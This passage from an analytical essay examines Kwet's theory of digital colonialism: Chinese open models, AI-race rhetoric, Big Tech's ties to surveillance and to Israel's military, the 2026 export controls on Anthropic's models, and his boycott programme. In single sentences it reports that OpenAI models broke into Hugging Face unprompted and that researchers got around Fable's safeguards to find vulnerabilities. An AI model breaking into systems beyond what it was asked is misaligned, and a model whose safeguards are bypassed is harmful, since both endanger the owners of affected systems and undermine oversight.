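The hospitals would depend on China for later versions, and those may be less free. Developers earn little from open models, and some Chinese companies have already changed their licences so that large commercial users must negotiate terms. A hospital could keep its old copy, but that would fall further behind each year. Switching to another model would be fairly easy, and Goujon and colleagues find that many companies already use several at once. They consider hardware much harder to replace. On balance, open-weight models reduce dependence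 in software but leave most of it in chips and cloud computing, where Kwet's figures are strongest.

Chinese chips could eventually change that as well, if China made enough of them to export. A hospital in Nairobi would need hardware for answering users' questions, which is less demanding than training a new model. But Huawei has struggled to sell AI chips abroad. It reportedly tried to sell small quantities in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, with little success under American pressure. Huawei's Ascend 910C system also uses 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing power, a serious drawback where electricity is scarce.

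If Huawei overcame these problems, a country could run Chinese models on Chinese chips in data centres that Chinese companies operate. Goujon and colleagues believe Beijing wants this because free models alone give it little lasting hold over anyone. Kwet's definition of digital colonialism doesn't specify who dominates, so under it such a country could become China's digital colony.

### Who gains from talk of a race

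Kwet says the US and China are not equal contenders. Other writers have looked more closely at who finds it useful to present them that way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter that warned of China's growing abilities and offered a five-point plan. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the same threat in an essay against AI safety regulation, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

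The argument can help the companies resist regulation and obtain public money, because if America is about to lose, any rule that slows its developers also helps China, and funding them counts as national defence. The AI Now Institute writes that attempts to stoke fear of falling behind "are designed to emphasize urgency and spur policy action". It cites a 2022 report from a group chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, which warned that America was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its position. According to Kwet's figures, however, American companies were then taking most of the world's software profits.

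Wang's advertisement doesn't show that he got what he wanted from the government, but the government did adopt its language. In July 2025 the Trump administration released an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". That month the president also ordered a programme to help groups of American companies export complete AI systems, from chips to applications, with diplomatic and financial support. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) found that Washington and large American companies were trying to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI. A government that accepts these as its only options may never consider building its own AI.

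The competition with China is real, even if people exaggerate the threat for profit. Chinese models are only months behind the frontier, which is a commercial problem for any company that charges for access to its own models. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its internal AI spending in 2026, partly by sending its engineers' routine work to cheaper Chinese models. *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report by the British think tank Common Wealth, is as critical of the companies as Kwet is, but it cites "China's prowess" as part of the reason Washington supports them so openly.

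Ní Chnáimh reports that Kwet's book has the US ahead of China in technology patents. *Beyond Big Tech Geopolitics*, from TNI, which also published his 2021 essay, puts China ahead in AI research and AI patents. Both may be right, since the first claim covers technology in general and the second only AI. Patent counts also don't measure how valuable the patents are. But the AI figures make "isn't even close" hard to defend as a description of research.

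In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an executive who spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China takes a more moderate view. He accepts that the competition is real but warns against basing a strategy on an incomplete understanding of it. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* goes further and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. This contradicts both Wang's advertisement and Kwet, who thinks the US achieved dominance long ago.

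The disagreement is partly about what people are competing for. Wang and Andreessen care about who builds the most powerful AI, where the lead is a matter of months, while Kwet cares about who owns and profits from the technology the rest of the world uses. China could match the best model next year while Kenyan offices kept using Windows, Gmail and Amazon's servers.

### Generative AI and hype

Kwet has written little specifically about generative AI, and his articles since 2023 address who owns it rather than how well it works. In the 2026 Truthdig article he discusses an American bill to halt construction of AI data centres and objects that it would leave corporations in control of AI. He warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which companies build systems capable of mass surveillance, the law restricts their use, and a later government removes the restriction. He does not reject the technology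 altogether, since he calls for "AI that produces global equality".

Kwet has called concern about AI's energy and water use "wildly overstated" at the global level, though he accepts that data centres can do serious local harm. In the 2026 article he estimates that AI will produce just under 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2035, even on high projections. His environmental case against Big Tech is instead that it concentrates wealth and speeds up polluting industries such as fast fashion and oil.

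Many of the industry's other critics call generative AI "hype", and they use the word for two different claims. Some mean that the systems do much less than their makers promise. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center described a "generative AI hype bubble" that was slowly deflating and would leave lasting damage. Events in 2026 have refuted this as a judgement of the technology's abilities. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Investors could still lose a great deal of money on AI, but that would not show that the technology doesn't work.

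Others mean that companies use promises about AI to justify their power and to distract from how they get it. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI hype masks the exploitation of African workers*, journalists who had spent a year investigating online piecework called hype "a tool or mechanism of power and control". They had interviewed people in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa who train systems like ChatGPT. Their claim could hold even for an excellent product, because a company can still underpay the people who train it. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* similarly treats AI as a matter of concentrated power. It points out that newer companies had seemed likely to disrupt the market, but much the same few companies stayed in charge.

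Kwet's theory fits the claim about power and does not need the claim about performance. If anything, better AI makes it more important who owns it, but it also makes dependence harder to refuse. A country that rejected American AI in 2021 gave up fairly little, but one that did so in 2026 would leave its hospitals, banks and programmers without some of the most capable tools, unless Chinese models were good enough for the work.

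## The firms as part of US power, and Kwet's case for a boycott

Kwet thinks countries that find American technology too useful to refuse can't count on US regulators to restrain the companies that own it. In his 2024 Al Jazeera essay on Israel, which ZNetwork also published, he called Big Tech companies "modern-day East India companies" and an extension of American imperial power. If he is right, the US government gains from their dominance abroad and has little reason to end it, so the pressure to restrain them has to come from elsewhere.

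British history supports this reasoning better than Kwet's brief comparison does. The East India Company was a private business with its own army, and Parliament regulated it more and more tightly from 1773. In 1858 the Crown took over the Company's government of India, but Indians remained under British rule until 1947. Still, Microsoft has no army and governs no territory, so Kwet has to show how it and its peers are tied to states that do.

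### Spying and policing

One of these ties is PRISM, a US surveillance programme that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Kwet recounts that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and others shared information with the National Security Agency, whose targets included countries in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. The companies said they did only what the law required. That makes them look less like willing partners, but the agency could still read a Brazilian's emails because an American company stored them.

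Kwet's research on policing is more original and mostly concerns Microsoft. The company's little-known Public Safety and Justice Division sells its own products and works with other surveillance companies that run theirs on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft developed the Domain Awareness System, also called Microsoft Aware, with the New York police. The system combines camera feeds, sensor readings and police records on one platform. Police in Brazil and Singapore later bought it. Kwet also found police cars with facial recognition cameras in Cape Town and Durban. He told The Good Robot that nobody would have known about the Durban car if someone hadn't posted a video of it on YouTube.

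Others have documented similar work by Microsoft. Fortune (2020) reported that eighteen activist and civil rights groups urged the company that year to end its partnership with the New York police. AFSC, a Quaker organisation that investigates companies, lists Microsoft's offender-tracking system in Britain and its police software in San Diego. Microsoft therefore sells such products to rich countries as well as poor ones.

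The evidence on prisons is thinner. Netopia Solutions, a Moroccan partner of Microsoft, offers prison software with a feature called "escape management", but Kwet could not establish which prisons use it. The Good Robot's hosts corrected their introduction, which wrongly said that South African prisons relied on Microsoft. Kwet also corrected his own remark in the interview that Microsoft "funds militaries", since the company works with them but does not fund them.

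Some of his conclusions go further than this evidence. He suggests that Africans serve as a "laboratory" for policing technology, as Filipinos did under American rule, but Microsoft Aware began in New York and went abroad afterwards. In his introduction to *The Cambridge Handbook of Race and Surveillance*, Kwet writes that the United States is "directly administering mass surveillance in South Africa", but South African officers drive the police cars and decide whom to watch.

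### Israel's military and the American cloud

The Al Jazeera essay describes a much closer relationship. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to Israel's government and military. Kwet writes that the contract guarantees service even if activists organise a boycott. He compares the companies' role with that of IBM, the main supplier of computers for apartheid South Africa's population registry and for the passport system that sorted people by race. Who Profits, a research centre he cites, says IBM also designed and runs an Israeli system that holds personal data on Palestinians.

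Kwet was more careful about the companies' role in the bombing of Gaza. The Israeli army was using AI systems called Lavender and The Gospel to choose targets. Kwet claimed that foreign technology companies supplied much of the infrastructure, such as chips, software and cloud computing, but wrote that it was "not clear" how far they were directly involved in the systems.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025, based on internal company data and interviews, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

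An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to help transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Officers could then search the text for exchanges such as people giving each other directions, and check the results against the military's own targeting systems to find a location. American services thus contributed to targeting, though the reporters did not find that the services chose the targets. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation. The military said that its analysts examined targets independently and that AI had often helped it reduce civilian casualties.

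In *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare*, Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) report that Google did not answer specific questions about limits on wartime use. The company told them it was committed to AI that "supports national security", and that month it dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance. The year before, it had fired about 50 workers after a sit-in over the war.

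Microsoft declined to comment at first. In May, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it had sold AI and cloud services to Israel's defence ministry, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, so its review could not have ruled out such use.

Microsoft changed course after the Guardian reported in August that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. In September its president, Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's services. Intelligence sources told the Guardian, in a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit had already moved the recordings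 and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups wanted Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses. Amazon did not acknowledge an inquiry from EFF, an American digital rights group.

These reports confirm Kwet's claim about infrastructure and give a clearer picture of its use than he had. They are weaker support for calling the companies an extension of the American state, because the US government hardly appears in them. Microsoft itself decided to disable the services, under pressure from journalists and its own employees. It had already said in May that its terms of use bound Israel's military like any other customer. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University compared this to a tank manufacturer telling a country how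 it could use its tanks. In this case Microsoft, rather than Washington, held considerable power over a foreign government.

### The 2026 export controls

The US government used such a power itself on 12 June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It was unclear whether the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer.

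The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official had accused the company of "recklessness". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws.

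The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter against the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists promises to the government, including earlier access to future models for testing. Some American organisations had been allowed to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners.

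This episode gives Kwet's theory considerable support. A government that answers only to Americans could decide whether anyone in Nairobi used an American model, and its order sorted people by nationality. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a small group in California colonises everyone alike. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a later case, in which OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a broad launch in July. The rules behind such decisions were still secret in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that it was unknown whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

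But the company and the state were at odds. Anthropic objected publicly and was already in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Amazon, whose researchers had found the weakness, is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Kwet's phrase "an extension of American imperial power" suggests that companies and the government pursue the same ends, but here they didn't. The East India Company also fought with its government, though, and people abroad had no say in either dispute.

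### Why Kwet rejects antitrust

Antitrust law restrains monopolies and can break them up. In *Digital Ecosocialism*, Kwet objects that it treats the size and unfair practices of big companies as the problem and does not challenge capitalism or American power. If a US court split Google into separate companies for search, phones and cloud computing, stronger competition might lower prices for a school in Limpopo. But all three companies would still be American, and a South African rival would still need a fortune to challenge them. Kwet writes that more than half the world's people live on less than $7.40 a day, and that nobody asks how they are supposed to compete.

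Kwet is just as critical of European regulators. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, became famous for her cases against American companies, but she also wanted Europe to double its number of "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) from 122. Kwet concludes that Europe wants a larger share of the same business. A Kenyan customer would gain little from paying rent to a German company instead of an American one.

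This shows that antitrust is not enough, but it could still help. Kwet himself wants to force large social networks to interoperate, so that their users can communicate across networks. The EU already imposes a version of this on the biggest messaging services. Breaking up a company would also leave each part with less money for lobbying. Kwet concedes that "progressive digital capitalism" is better than the neoliberal kind, but objects that it keeps private property and growth, and so cannot prevent digital colonialism.

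### The Digital Tech Deal

Kwet's alternative is the Digital Tech Deal, his programme for common ownership. Its ten points are:

1. Keep the digital economy within social and planetary limits.
2. Phase out intellectual property.
3. Put physical infrastructure under common ownership.
4. Replace private investment with public subsidies and production.
5. Decentralise the internet.
6. Put platforms under common ownership.
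7. Do the same with data and the knowledge that comes from it.
8. Ban forced advertising.
9. Replace the military, police, prisons and security agencies with community-run safety services.
10. End the digital divide, including the gap in who owns server farms and research facilities.

Phasing out intellectual property would remove the legal basis for much of the rent in Kwet's theory. He cites the economist Dean Baker's estimate that patents and copyrights cost consumers an extra $1 trillion a year. Without copyright, a school could install as many copies of Microsoft Office as it liked, but Microsoft could still keep the source code secret or run the program only on its own servers. Ending copyright would also make it impossible to enforce the licences that require developers to share their changes to free software, because those licences rely on copyright. Kwet would need a separate law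 requiring companies to publish their code, and he does want social networks to "open up" theirs.

Patents and copyrights also give investors a reason to pay for research. Kwet would use public money instead, in a system modelled on Dan Hind's plan for a British Digital Cooperative, in which public institutions give citizens places to meet and a say over what to fund. Hind intended the cooperative to compete with private companies in one country. Kwet would extend the model to the whole industry worldwide, but he names no budget. Much of today's spending on AI comes from investors who expect enormous profits, and if they stopped investing, governments would have to replace that money or accept slower progress.

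Common ownership of infrastructure is easier to picture, at least for undersea cables. Kwet proposes that an international consortium build and run them at cost. If a cable cost $1 billion and lasted 25 years, the consortium would have to recover $40 million a year, plus maintenance and interest on its loans. A private owner who wanted a 10 per cent return would also need up to $100 million a year in profit. Groups of telephone companies have shared the cost of cables for decades, so the arrangement has some precedent.

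Server farms are harder, because many of them are in the United States. If the US government took over Amazon's, people abroad would depend directly on the state that cut off Fable 5. Kwet wants communities to own them instead, and proposes reparations to pay for servers and research centres in countries that cannot afford their own. He doesn't say which community would own a server farm in Virginia that serves people in Africa.

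For data, Kwet points to DECODE, a project in Barcelona and Amsterdam that let residents contribute information, such as air pollution readings, while keeping control of it. Another project, Solid, stores each person's data in a "pod" that apps may use only on terms the person accepts. A commuter in Nairobi could then share her journeys with bus route planners but not with an advertiser. If everyone can refuse in this way, the data isn't really common property, but letting a majority overrule her would take away her control. Kwet wants both privacy and democratic decisions and does not explain which should take priority when they conflict.

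His proposals for AI come under the ninth point. He would ban autonomous weapons, which he says "have no practical use beyond violence", and regulate other AI tightly enough to limit its presence in society, even where it might do some good. Under the same point he would abolish the police and the military, though someone would have to enforce these rules. A country that disarmed first would also have to trust its neighbours to do the same. Limits on civilian AI could do harm too, because it can now find dangerous software flaws before criminals do.

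### Degrowth

The first point commits the programme to degrowth. Kwet cites estimates that the world can sustainably extract about 50 billion tons of materials a year and now extracts 100 billion. He told The Good Robot that degrowth meant capping resource use and reducing it "a little bit", but these figures imply halving it.

The cuts would also have to be very unequal. If rich countries used 60 of the 100 billion tons and poor countries kept using the other 40, rich countries would have to cut their use to 10. These shares are invented, but they show why Kwet ties degrowth to redistribution. With a fixed total, poor countries can use more only if rich ones use less. Shrinking economies also usually bring in less tax, which would make it harder to fund research publicly.

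According to a figure Kwet cites, digital technology produced 4 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and its energy use was growing by 9 per cent a year. His most practical remedy, in *Digital Degrowth*, is to end planned obsolescence, the practice of designing devices so that people soon have to replace them. If phones lasted six years instead of three, factories could make half as many.

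### The boycott

Kwet proposes a campaign of boycott, divestment and sanctions against Big Tech, modelled on the one against apartheid South Africa. Public bodies would cancel their contracts and switch to "People's Tech", universities would sell their shares, and governments would impose sanctions on American, Chinese and other technology corporations. He rejects milder measures, citing the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct that let American companies keep profiting from business in South Africa when many anti-apartheid activists wanted them to leave. He also doubts that unions can do much more than protect workers in the meantime, and compares unionising Big Tech to "unionizing the East India companies".

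The dependence Kwet describes is also the main obstacle to his boycott, and it is greatest for the countries he wants to free. A Kenyan ministry that dropped Microsoft would have to replace its email, its office software and perhaps its servers, whereas an American who refused to buy South African fruit in the 1980s gave up very little. Kerala managed to leave Google within a year, but it had its own state technology company and a government data centre.

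The Israeli case offers Kwet some encouragement, because employees and journalists got Microsoft to give up part of a military contract, which US regulators had not done. It also suggests that he is right to target the whole industry, since the intelligence unit reportedly planned to move to Amazon. But it counts against his low opinion of unions. Microsoft had fired two workers for organising a vigil for Palestinians, and a strong union might have protected them.

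### Hardware, and a more modest plan

Even a successful boycott would leave open who would make the hardware. Volunteers can write an operating system but not manufacture an advanced processor, which takes American designs, Dutch equipment and factories in East Asia. Common ownership of that supply chain would need the consent of all those countries, or a revolution in each. Kwet admits in his book that "we need to figure out how to socialise the multifaceted supply chain across borders". Ní Chnáimh, who quotes the line, questions whether anyone could make such hardware on equal terms.

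She also finds "no straightforward path toward implementation" but thinks that is acceptable for now. Kwet expects change to require strikes and civil disobedience on an unprecedented scale. Ní Chnáimh doubts such a movement would begin with digital technology, because its supply chains are hard to see.

Rikap, Durand and colleagues, in *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, propose an easier first step. They want non-profit international consortia to provide computing power, and new public institutions to run search engines and large AI models as commons. Private companies could still sell services through a public marketplace if they did not lock customers in. Governments would end their contracts with Big Tech and buy through this marketplace instead, giving the new services paying customers from the start. A public international research agency would take on some of the work that companies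 now do in private.

Kwet considers public options one of the reforms that miss the root of the problem, but he accepts that Hind's could be a "preliminary basis" for going further. Rikap and colleagues share his internationalism and his concern for ecological limits, and their proposal to end Big Tech contracts closely resembles the public-sector part of his boycott. They also want multilateral agreements to prevent governments from using public systems to spy on people, a danger that common ownership alone would not remove. Their consortia would still have to buy most of their processors from Nvidia.
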